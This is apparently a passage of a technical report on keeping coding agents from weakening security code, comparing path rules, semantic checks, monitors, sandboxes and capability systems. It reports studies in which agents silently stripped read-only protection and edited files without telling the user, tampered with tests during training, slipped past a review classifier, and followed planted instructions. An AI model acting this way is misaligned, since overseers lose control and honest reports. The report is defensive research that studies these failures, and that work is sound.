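Studies so far mostly measure results, and few record what an agent does right after it is blocked. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in environments with tightened security and counted the actions that were blocked. Under a strict profile based on US government standards, 675 of 2,051 runs had at least one. Blocked network connections affected 500 runs, missing privileges 283 and file restrictions 158.

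Agents kept trying to use the network, averaging 10.5 refusals per affected run. For files, the average was only about one, calculated from the published totals, which suggests that agents rarely ran into a file restriction again after the first time. They may have accepted the restriction or found another way to do the job, but the number of refusals doesn't show which.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) comes closest to the invoice team's situation. Some of its scenarios include both a file that is actually read-only and a written policy on protected files. In one, an agent in the middle of a large refactoring noticed that a file was read-only and looked for others like it. It then removed the protection, made its edit, continued through five more files and never told the user.

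In another case, the user had told the agent to apply a set of fixes to a file that turned out to be protected. The agent tried to get past the protection, and reported the problem only when it needed an administrator's password. These individual cases don't show how often agents do this, but they do show that a limit is much weaker if the agent's own account can lift it. File permissions have this weakness when the agent runs as the file's owner. A sandbox should be stronger, provided the agent can't change its settings.

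### Training on what still works

Agents learn partly from tasks that a program scores, and training reinforces whatever earns a pass. Training can therefore cause shifting in a way that a single run can't. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined training runs of one of Alibaba's Qwen models after closing some known leaks, for example by deleting later commits that revealed the answer.

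Runs that tampered with the tests passed 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs, so tampering no longer helped runs pass. Runs that tracked down an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time. Training would therefore favour searching for existing solutions, which was still possible. The team didn't publish matching figures from before it closed the leaks, so these figures don't measure d. About 8 percent of runs still tampered with the program that scores them, so agents hadn't given up the methods that no longer helped.

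The team then penalised suspicious behaviour during training, using a monitor that reviewed each whole run. On average across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent. The same monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so both figures would leave out any cheating it failed to detect. The share of runs that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40 to 61 percent, which is some evidence that the model was learning to do more than avoid detection.

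### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to protect security code by path, give agents work around it, and record where they make their changes, though the methods for one exist. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, lets agents edit only the files listed for each task, checks afterwards that every other file is unchanged, and records and reverses any violation. In later runs, Ghosh recorded the state of the files after every tool call, which would catch an agent that changes something and then changes it back.

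The experiment would need a project like the invoice application, with hidden tests of security behaviour, such as whether one customer can open another's invoice. It would also need three kinds of task:

- tasks that have nothing to do with the protected code, to measure how much the rule gets in the way
- tasks where the easiest solution is in the protected code but an acceptable one exists elsewhere
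- tasks that nobody can complete without changing the protected code, where the right response is to stop and report it

Each agent would do the same tasks under five conditions: no rule, only a written instruction, a deny rule on `auth`, the same deny rule backed by a sandbox, and a list of writable folders. Comparing the deny rule with and without the sandbox would show how many changes got through because the harness never checked them. The researchers would run the hidden tests on every finished program and trace each failure to the files that caused it. They would also have to count the runs where the agent stopped and reported the problem, because otherwise this good outcome would look the same as a failure to finish.

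Estimating d takes a lot of runs. In the invented example, with 200 runs under each condition, the margin of error for d would stretch from about 0.1 to 0.65, even if p were known exactly. Four times as many runs would halve that range. If unwanted changes to `auth` occurred in only 1 percent of runs, even 4,000 runs per condition would leave d uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. The tasks would therefore have to put agents under some pressure so that these changes happen more often, which would make the tasks less like everyday work.

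Half of the runs should start after a colleague has moved the permission function to `shared/access.py` but left the rule on `auth`. If agents in these runs damaged the permission check as often as agents with no rule, the rule's protection would have depended entirely on the function staying in `auth`. If they damaged it less often, that would suggest they had taken the rule as a hint about what the team cares about and applied it to the moved function.

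## Can a check on what a change does replace a check on where it is?

Semantic checks, such as program analysis, tests, proofs and review by models, can still apply to code after it moves out of `auth`. But they cover only certain effects, and they make mistakes that a path rule doesn't.

One change to the invoice application brings out the differences. Some old invoices have no recorded owner, and the permission function refuses to show them to any customer. The team wants all the application's defaults in one file, so it lifts the rule on `auth` for an afternoon and has an agent move this default to a new `shared/defaults.py`. Leaving out the rules for employees, the result is:

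```python
# shared/defaults.py
NO_OWNER = "deny"

# auth/permissions.py
from shared.defaults import NO_OWNER

def may_open(user, invoice):
    if invoice.owner is None:
        return NO_OWNER        # before the move: return False
    return invoice.owner == user.id
```

The invoice page shows the invoice if `may_open` returns a true value. Python counts any non-empty text as true, including the word "deny", so every logged-in customer can now open any invoice that has no owner. If the agent had written `NO_OWNER = False`, the program would have behaved as before.

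A good check would reject the faulty version and accept the correct one. A path rule can't do that, because both versions edit the same files. The import check would reject both, because protected code now imports from `shared`.

### Following the data

Data-flow analysis works out where each value in a program can travel, without running the program. An analysis tool builds a graph from the source files. Each node is a place that holds a value, such as a variable or a function's result, and each arrow shows that a value can pass from one place to another. An import adds arrows between files, so the tool can still follow a constant after someone moves it to another file.

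The team then has to specify what to look for. It might mark the database query as the source, the response to the customer as the destination, and `may_open` as the check that must come between them. The tool searches for any route from source to destination that skips the check. If an agent removes the call to `may_open` while tidying the invoice page, the tool finds such a route. But it flags neither version of the moved default, because both still call `may_open` before showing anything.

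The tool can catch the fault with a different search, by following `"deny"` from `shared/defaults.py` through `may_open` to the page and reporting that the page receives text instead of true or false. An ordinary type checker can do this if the programmer has declared the return type of `may_open`. But it would accept `NO_OWNER = True`, which has the right type and the same harmful effect. To catch that, the tool would have to determine that the function now returns true whenever the owner is missing, and somebody would have to specify that this is wrong.

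Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls faults like this logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

The team can use the old version as the standard instead of writing the rule down. They record the old version's responses to a set of requests, send the same requests to the new version, and look for responses that differ.

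Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, needed such a comparison to confirm that their refactored programs still worked as before. They ran each project's own tests on the refactored version. They also spent 48 hours generating inputs for the original program, replayed them on the refactored version, and kept only refactorings that produced no differences. They note that this raises confidence that the two programs are equivalent but does not guarantee it.

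The result depends on which inputs the team tries. Suppose one request in 2,000 concerns an invoice without an owner, and the team replays 1,000 recorded requests. The chance that none of them concerns such an invoice is

(1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the comparison would more likely than not miss the faulty default. Getting that chance below 5 percent would take about 6,000 requests.

Choosing the cases deliberately works much better here. An invoice's owner can be missing, the customer, or someone else, and the customer's session can be valid or expired. That makes six cases, and the two versions differ in only one of them, where a logged-in customer asks for an invoice with no owner. But whoever lists the cases has to think of including a missing owner.

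Comparing the code's behavior before and after a change works well for refactoring because the behavior is supposed to stay the same. When the agent adds a feature, the intended changes also show up as differences, and someone has to separate them from the mistakes.

### Stating the property

Tests and proofs start from a property that the program should keep. In the invoice application, one such property is that no request without a valid session reaches the function that fetches invoices. A test can send a request with no session, then one with an expired session, and confirm that the function never runs. If the test uses the page's web address and detects calls to the function, moving the function to another file requires changing at most one name in the test.

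Both versions of the moved default pass this test, and rightly, because everyone who can now open the ownerless invoices has logged in. The team needs another property. For every request r and invoice i:

if the response to r shows i, then owner(i) = customer(r)

A test checks this only on examples, while a proof covers every request and every invoice. The proof for the correct version has two cases. If the invoice has no owner, `may_open` returns `False` and the page shows nothing. If it has an owner, `may_open` returns `True` only when that owner is the customer. In the faulty version, the page shows the invoice in the first case even though it doesn't belong to the customer, so no valid proof exists.

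The proof also relies on facts about other files, for example that the page never shows an invoice without calling `may_open`. The proof's author has to establish each fact from the code, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, will reject the proof if one is missing. This solves much of the problem of listing the dependency closure, as long as the mathematical model of the system includes everything that matters.

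### What agents can now prove

Proofs about real software used to take far more work than most teams could manage. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

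*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that started from fuzz harnesses, short programs that many libraries already include to feed the library random input and try to make it crash. The project compiled each library and its harness into a single program, then automatically generated a formal statement that the program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof of that statement in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to review it because Rocq's checker verifies it.

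The proofs show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally without a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. Some harnesses use assertions to check more demanding properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing data returns the original.

The invoice team could in principle write a harness with an assertion that fails whenever a customer receives someone else's invoice. But the model of the machine covers single-threaded programs compiled for one type of processor and running on Linux, and a Python web application that talks to a separate database would need a much larger model. The faulty default also never causes a crash, so a proof that the application doesn't crash would not rule it out.

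Lim and colleagues object more generally that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. In their example, a library function returns the next piece of a file each time a program calls it. The first call is safe, but the second can read past the end of the data. If the harness calls the function only once, the proof is correct but the library still has the bug. In the 29 libraries they examined, the harnesses called an average of 22.1 percent of the functions available to other programs.

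Lim and colleagues used agents to write new harnesses that allow any legal sequence of calls and cover 89.3 percent of the functions on average. Nobody has yet proved the "never crashes" statement for these harnesses, which were published as a challenge. For the invoice application, a comparable gap would be a proof that covers only one request per session. It would leave out the customer who opens their own invoice and then changes the number in the web address.

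Some developers have proved properties closer to what an application is for. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how critical parts of the Monad blockchain were verified and reports bugs there that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. A proof still doesn't cover software that it assumes works. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the Lean runtime. Agents had written a compression library that runs on it and proved the library correct, but the proof assumed that the runtime worked.

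### The reviewing model in auto mode

A model can judge an action even if nobody has stated a property to check. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. A fast pass gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons about the same information before deciding. The model is instructed to compare the action with more than 20 block rules, such as those against destroying data or disabling logging, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

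When Anthropic first described the classifier, it received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed tool outputs because they might contain planted instructions. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

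Auto mode wouldn't catch the faulty default, because edits inside the project skip the classifier. Sending the edit to the classifier anyway might not help much. It would receive the line `NO_OWNER = "deny"`, which looks safe, but not the contents of the invoice page the agent had read. Much of its job is judging whether the user authorised an action, and the team did ask for this move.

Published error rates for the classifier vary widely. Most come from Anthropic, but besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test.

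| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's ordinary use, 10,000 tool calls | not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers (August 2026) | 11% | not measured |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | 7% | not measured |
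| Stress test, 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17 percent comes from so few actions that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

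The stress test was harder because it varied how precisely the user had stated the task and how much damage a mistake could do. The 128 scenarios involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files. Of 142 overreaching actions, 115 got through. The published rates imply that 51 of them never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allowed them at an earlier step. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the overreaching actions that did reach it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the current version.

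So the classifier is good at stopping obviously dangerous commands but much worse when the danger depends on how far the user's permission extends. A one-line change to a default is among the harder cases. The model judges in the cheating experiments were similarly uneven, catching every cheat on small problems in Ghosh's tests but missing many in *ImpossibleBench*'s larger projects.

People aren't obviously better than an automated check at catching dangerous commands. In the August test, Anthropic hired professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and developers might take more care with their own code. But the testers' refusal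 rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, and long sessions are common in real work.

### Rice's theorem

No semantic check can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

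This is because such a procedure could be used to solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose a tool could always determine whether an application ever shows an invoice to the wrong customer. For any program Q, we could build an application that runs Q in isolation, discards its output, and then shows every invoice to everyone. This application leaks invoices if Q finishes and not otherwise. The tool could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

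Every semantic check must therefore miss some bad programs, reject some good ones, or leave some undecided. For example, if the agent had moved the default to `settings.toml`, a tool that reads only Python files couldn't determine its value. The tool could treat the value as safe and miss the fault, treat it as dangerous and reject the correct version too, or report the case as undecided. This gap is easy to close by having the tool read the settings file, but Rice's theorem means others will always remain.

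The theorem is less of an obstacle for one team than for the designer of a general tool, because the team needs answers only about its own program and can insist that security code stay simple. `may_open` has no loops, so a tool given the value of `NO_OWNER` can work out what the function returns in every case. If the tool can't do this for a more complicated function, the team can reject the change and ask the agent to rewrite the function.

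The theorem doesn't apply to path rules, because a file's location isn't something the program computes. The harness can always decide whether a path matches a pattern.

### Different verdicts on equivalent code

A model's verdict can depend on how the code is written as well as on what it does. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on C and C++ projects with known vulnerabilities and on refactored versions that kept those vulnerabilities. The refactorings followed patterns from real commits. The share of runs in which the agent found and triggered the vulnerability fell from 32.8 to 19.1 percent, averaged over the models and types of refactoring. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex it fell from 63.3 to 36.8 percent, and with four times the budget the gap between the original and refactored code was still 19.8 points.

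The drop probably overstates what refactoring does in general. Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, so any change was more likely to make them harder than easier. The agents also had to search a whole project for a vulnerability and produce an input that triggered it. A reviewer of the moved default has an easier job because it can compare a few lines before and after.

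Studies of models that only classify code as vulnerable or safe found similar problems. *SoK* (2025) tested six large language models and one smaller specialised model, and renaming misled all of them. A model's accuracy on unaltered code was a poor predictor of how easily it was misled. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that rewriting code without changing its function sometimes lowered and sometimes raised detection, both for coding agents and for models on their own.

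Renaming a file or function can change a model reviewer's verdict, so the reviewer has some of the same weakness as path rules. This gives the invoice team a reason not to rely on a model alone when an agent restructures security code. A test that requests an ownerless invoice through the web page gives the same result however the agent arranges or names the code behind it.

### Asking the author for evidence

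The team can require whoever makes a change to supply a proof that it is safe, so that the check only has to verify the proof. Finding a proof may take weeks or be impossible, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. The checker rejects every change that lacks a valid proof, including some good changes that nobody could prove safe. If the checker and the model of the system are sound, it won't accept a change that breaks the stated property.

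Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits AI authors particularly well, and would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

The agent might also meet the requirement in a way nobody wanted. An application that never shows any invoice satisfies the ownership property, so the team must also require that customers can open their own invoices. The project by Anthropic and Theorem had the same problem, because Claude could have made a program impossible to crash by removing the program's functionality. According to Lim and colleagues, the project penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

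Most teams that run a Python web application can't yet ask for a full proof, but they can ask for weaker evidence. For the moved default, the agent could submit the six cases with each version's result. The team's build system should then run the cases itself, because the results the agent reports may be wrong.

The agent must not be able to edit the standard it has to meet. If it can change the ownership property, the list of cases or the program that checks them, it can weaken any of these until its change passes. A path rule can protect these files well, because they are few and have little reason to move. The rule would still have to cover everything the checking program imports and the settings that make the build system run it.

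## Do limits on what code can do survive restructuring?

A semantic check must detect a harmful change to stop it, but limits on what code can do work without detecting the harm. Code that can't reach the customer database can't leak it, no matter what it is written to do or which file it is in. Such limits should therefore survive restructuring well if they don't depend on file locations, but many systems that restrict agents still depend on them.

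### References in place of names

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, in a paper about programs sharing one computer. Each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each one points to an object, such as a segment of memory or a folder, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The operating system keeps the list, so a program can use its entries but can't invent new ones. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) trace to this work the idea that a program can hold authority, narrow it and pass it on. They add that it is easy to pass a capability on but not to narrow it first.

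Programming languages can apply the same idea to the objects inside a program. In Mark Miller's version, from his 2006 thesis *Robust Composition*, an object can get a reference to another object in only four ways: it has the reference from the start, it creates the other object, its own creator gives it the reference, or an object that already holds the reference passes it on. None of these depends on where the code is stored.

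Suppose the invoice page works like this:

```python
# pages/invoices.py
from shared.layout import layout

def show(invoices, number):
    return layout(invoices.get(number))
```

Protected code creates the `invoices` object for each request, and the object returns only the logged-in customer's invoices. A colleague has moved the `layout` function from the same file to `shared/layout.py`, where it still receives one invoice. If `layout` had no other references before the move, it has none now.

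In ordinary Python, however, that isn't much of a limit. `shared/layout.py` can import `shared/database.py` and read every invoice, because any code in the process can open the connection (this is called ambient authority). Passing narrow objects is still a good habit because it makes the safe way to write a page the easy way, even though Python doesn't enforce it.

Even if the language enforces it, the team still has to protect the code that hands out the references. If the agent can edit `app.py`, it can give the page the whole database. Moving a function can also give other code more authority, even when the function itself gains none. For example, if a function that needs the whole database moves to `shared` and keeps the connection in a variable there, the rest of that file can use the connection too.

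### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when a name comes from one party and the right to use it comes from another. Customers of a firm that sold computer time could run its compiler and name a file for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics and the firm kept its billing records. A customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

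With capabilities, the customer would have opened the output file and passed the compiler a reference to it. They couldn't have passed a reference to the billing file because they didn't have one.

The formatter that rewrote `auth/login.py` was a deputy of this kind, since the agent gave it only a folder name and it used its own right to write. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give an Android example in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app. They find the same pattern in groups of agents, where a message from one agent leads another with more rights to act. A single coding agent can also be a deputy, because it has the user's rights and reads text from strangers. The programs around it can be deputies too. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped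 four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* described cases where trusted programs outside a sandbox ran files that an agent had written inside it.

### The agent at work and the program it writes

An agent works with the rights that the harness and the sandbox give it. The program it writes runs later, usually on another machine, with its own rights. Even if a sandbox kept the agent out of the customer database, the agent could still write a page that shows the whole database to every visitor once the team releases the page. Limits on the agent and limits on the program protect against different things, so neither can replace the other.

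A sandbox is the simplest limit on the agent itself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and users give them more access. A sandbox limits the damage even when the model's judgement fails.

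*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox. Commands in the sandbox can reach only the folders and network hosts that the user allows. This is close to the original idea of a capability, because a command can't reach a folder under any name unless the user passed it in. But if the user passes in the whole project, the sandbox doesn't distinguish between `auth` and `pages`, so there is no boundary inside the project for restructuring to break.

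### Permissions that expire

An agent often needs a file for only part of a job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and revokes temporary permissions. For each task, somebody writes a contract listing the files the agent starts with, other files it may request, and the events that end each permission.

In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to `src/serialization.py`, which the agent can't access at first. When the agent requests access, the monitor finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that stretch of work. The handle stops working once the tests pass. The monitor launches the tests itself, so the agent's statement that it has finished doesn't affect the permission.

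Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs of a test. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. This shows that withdrawal works, but it doesn't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work.

PORTICO's restrictions left some work unfinished. In 185 runs on tasks that mostly required extra files, PORTICO completed 87 percent, compared with 97 percent for a fixed list of permitted files. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant requests completed 21 percent. None of PORTICO's runs went out of scope, while about 8 percent did under the fixed list, but the contract that set what the monitor blocked also defined what counted as out of scope. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, every arrangement, including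 unrestricted access, finished without a forbidden action, so PORTICO had nothing to prevent.

PORTICO's contracts name files by path. If a colleague renames `src/serialization.py`, the agent's request matches no rule and the job stalls, which is inconvenient but safe. If a colleague moves the invoice application's permission function into a file that the contract lists, the agent gets access to that function. A handle controls how long the agent can use a file, but not what other people put in it.

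Santos-Grueiro tested contracts with errors in them and found that the monitor also applies a mistaken grant exactly as it applies a correct one. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 surveyed works assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy.

### Rules on tool arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls by their arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, and one item is to post a summary to the user's Slack account. A rule allows the agent to send Slack messages only when the recipient is `alice`, the user's own account name. No rule allows it to send email, so a planted instruction to forward the inbox fails.

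A language model writes these rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any change that adds permissions needs approval. A planted instruction may mislead the model, but the model can't widen the rules unnoticed.

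Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6 percent of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the requests probably wouldn't tire a user.

The method works well for messages and payments because the arguments, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment, reveal most of what the call will do. The arguments of a file edit are a path and some text. A rule on the path has all the weaknesses of path-based rules, and a rule on the text would require working out what the new code does.

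### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a design for resisting prompt injection, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), that model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no access to tools, processes emails, web pages and other outside text when the program needs it. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, and security policies can use those records to stop private data from reaching the wrong recipient.

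CaMeL calls the information attached to a value "capabilities". In this report's terms they are closer to labels, because they travel with data and are used in policy checks, and holding one doesn't give a program access to anything.

The labels can get lost when several agents share a job. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. An instruction planted in the database could therefore change what the third agent did. A Linux security label is lost in much the same way when someone copies a function into another file. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the record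 of where the data came from.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 planted instructions per model:

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These tests used no security policies on data, so the results measure the effect of separating the plan from untrusted text, not the value of the labels.

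CaMeL also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed on a second benchmark, which consists of multi-step professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that. In tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

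Whether CaMeL is worth its drawbacks depends on the attacks a team expects. Without any protection, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5 percent of cases and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had little to prevent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since a large study that adapted its attacks to each model had some success against every leading model it tested.

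Another reason CaMeL fits coding badly is that its first model has to plan the tool calls before it sees any outside text, but an agent fixing the authentication bug doesn't know which file to edit until it has read the code. If the team treats the whole repository as trusted, the agent can plan as usual, but a comment planted in an outside package is then trusted too.

### Granting effects

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a permission, which allows one specific operation, from authority, which is all the resources someone can access and all the effects they can cause. Wei and Xiong propose granting effects directly. Before a task starts, the user or organisation issues a list of allowed effects, such as reading the third-quarter receipts and disclosing a summary to Alice. Each tool call comes with an effect contract, a signed list of everything the call might do. The system allows the call only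 if the allowed effects cover everything in the contract.

For a call c, let E(c) be its actual effects, κ(c) the effects in its contract, and G the effects the user granted. The argument for safety is then short:

E(c) ⊆ κ(c) ⊆ G

The first step holds if the contract is complete, and the system checks the second before it allows the call. Together they mean the call can't do anything the user didn't grant. If a receipt contains the planted text "also copy finance-bob", the agent may try to send Bob the summary. That call's contract includes disclosure to Bob, which is not in the grant, so the system refuses the call without needing a model to recognise the trick.

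Wei and Xiong prove five results, each under stated conditions:

| Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| An agent can't delegate more authority than it has | signed grants, and a check on every effect |
| Text that the agent reads can't widen the grant | the same |
| Every effect that occurs is within the grant | the same, plus complete contracts |
| Agents sharing a budget can't exceed it | a ledger that reserves each amount in a single step and never counts a retry twice |
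| Restrictions survive when a task passes between systems | a check on every effect, and labels and limits that keep their meaning at each boundary |

The proofs take a few lines each, so nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The second proof also assumes that contracts are complete, meaning that a permitted call does nothing outside its contract. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that nobody can prove this for outside services. Checking every effect is also a long way off. They cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41 percent of which offered tools without any authentication.

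Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their model and found that none covered all of it. They haven't measured a deployment of their own, so there is no evidence yet of how much useful work the checks would block or how much overhead they would add.

For a coding agent, the hardest part would be writing the contract for an edit. Editing `shared/access.py` immediately changes only that file, but the invoice team cares about what happens after release, when a customer may be able to open someone else's invoice. A contract that lists only the changed file amounts to a path rule. Including the later effect would require predicting what the new program does, and by Rice's theorem no general method can always do that. A cautious contract could list that effect for every file in the dependency closure, but then the system would refuse all work on the invoice page.

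### What a package can reach

None of the limits on the agent apply to the program once the team releases it. Limits on the program itself are often set for each package, which suits defending against supply-chain attacks in which a trusted package starts to do something new.

Google's Capslock reports what packages written in the language Go can do. It follows function calls from a package through its dependencies and lists those that end in sensitive operations, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program. If a new version of a text-formatting package gains network access, the report makes the change easy to notice. Moving code doesn't hide what it can do, because Capslock follows calls to the code's new location. In Go each folder is a package, so a function that opens files may appear under another package after a move, but the application as a whole still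 has the same abilities.

However, Capslock doesn't block anything. It also can't follow calls through some Go features, such as those that bypass the language's usual memory rules, so it reports any use of them as a warning. Network access is also a broad category, so a package that already contacts one server for good reasons looks no different when it starts sending data to another.

LavaMoat enforces limits while a JavaScript program runs. The developers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask created it to contain harmful packages. It runs each package in a separate compartment, with access only to the built-in functions and other packages that a policy file allows. LavaMoat can generate the policy by analysing the packages, but someone still has to review the changes when a package needs more access.

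LavaMoat treats all of the application's own code as a single trusted unit, so moving a function from `auth` to `shared` leaves it unrestricted. Moving it into a separate package would put it under a policy.

### Deno, Node.js and Java

Deno and Node.js, two programs for running JavaScript outside a browser, can limit what a whole process does. Deno refuses access to files, the network and other programs until the user grants it, and the user can limit that access to particular folders or hosts. Node.js has a similar permission system, but users have to switch it on. According to its documentation, the system is like a seat belt in that it protects trusted code from its own mistakes, but it isn't guaranteed to stop malicious code.

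In both, all the modules in a process normally share the same rights, so moving a function between files doesn't expand what it can do. But this is still ambient authority. If one page needs the customer database, the process must have access to it, so every page does too. The file permissions also name paths, so a secret loses its protection if it moves to a folder the process may read.

Python has no comparable built-in system, but the invoice team could get some of the benefit by splitting the application into two processes. One would hold the database password, check who owns an invoice and return only what the customer may see. The other would run the pages without the password. The team could then restructure the page code freely, because no function in that process could reach the database directly. The split would take some work, and the code in the first process would still need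 protection.

Java could go further and give different parts of one process different rights. Under its Security Manager, a policy file granted rights to code based on where Java had loaded it from or who had signed it. When code tried to open a file, Java checked every caller in the chain and normally refused unless all of them had the right to open it. This defended against confused deputies, because a caller without that right couldn't simply have a library open the file for it.

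It also made restructuring awkward. If a developer moved a helper into a separate library, that library might need rights of its own before the program would work again. The library's author could mark a section of code as privileged so that its callers didn't need the same rights, but then had to make sure that callers couldn't abuse it.

Java's maintainers announced in 2021 that they would remove the Security Manager, and they permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in 2025. The 2021 proposal, JEP 411, says that its original purpose, confining small programs downloaded by web browsers, had disappeared, and that few server applications used it. Policies were hard to write because they had to list everything an application needed. Because of the rule about callers, developers often had to give their own code all the rights that their libraries needed, which went against least privilege.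 More than a thousand methods in Java's standard library had to include permission checks, which slowed programs down and took effort to maintain. A system that restricts code precisely can still fail because hardly anyone is willing to write the policies.

### Capabilities in types

A compiler can enforce some of these limits. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental feature of the Scala language that records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String -> Unit` takes text and can't affect anything outside itself. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` may also use the file `f`. If code uses a capability that its type doesn't allow, the compiler rejects it before it runs.

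Of the mechanisms here, recording a function's outside effects in its type comes closest to a limit that doesn't depend on where code is stored. Suppose a function that lays out an invoice moves to a helper file, and an agent later makes it write to a log. Its type changes, so any caller that requires a function with no outside effects stops compiling, even though the function has moved.

Types also remove some of the inconvenience of older capability systems, in which programmers had to pass each reference through a long chain of calls. Those systems banned capabilities that any code could reach by name, because nobody could tell which code used them. Scala's types make that use visible, so a program can safely include some of these capabilities.

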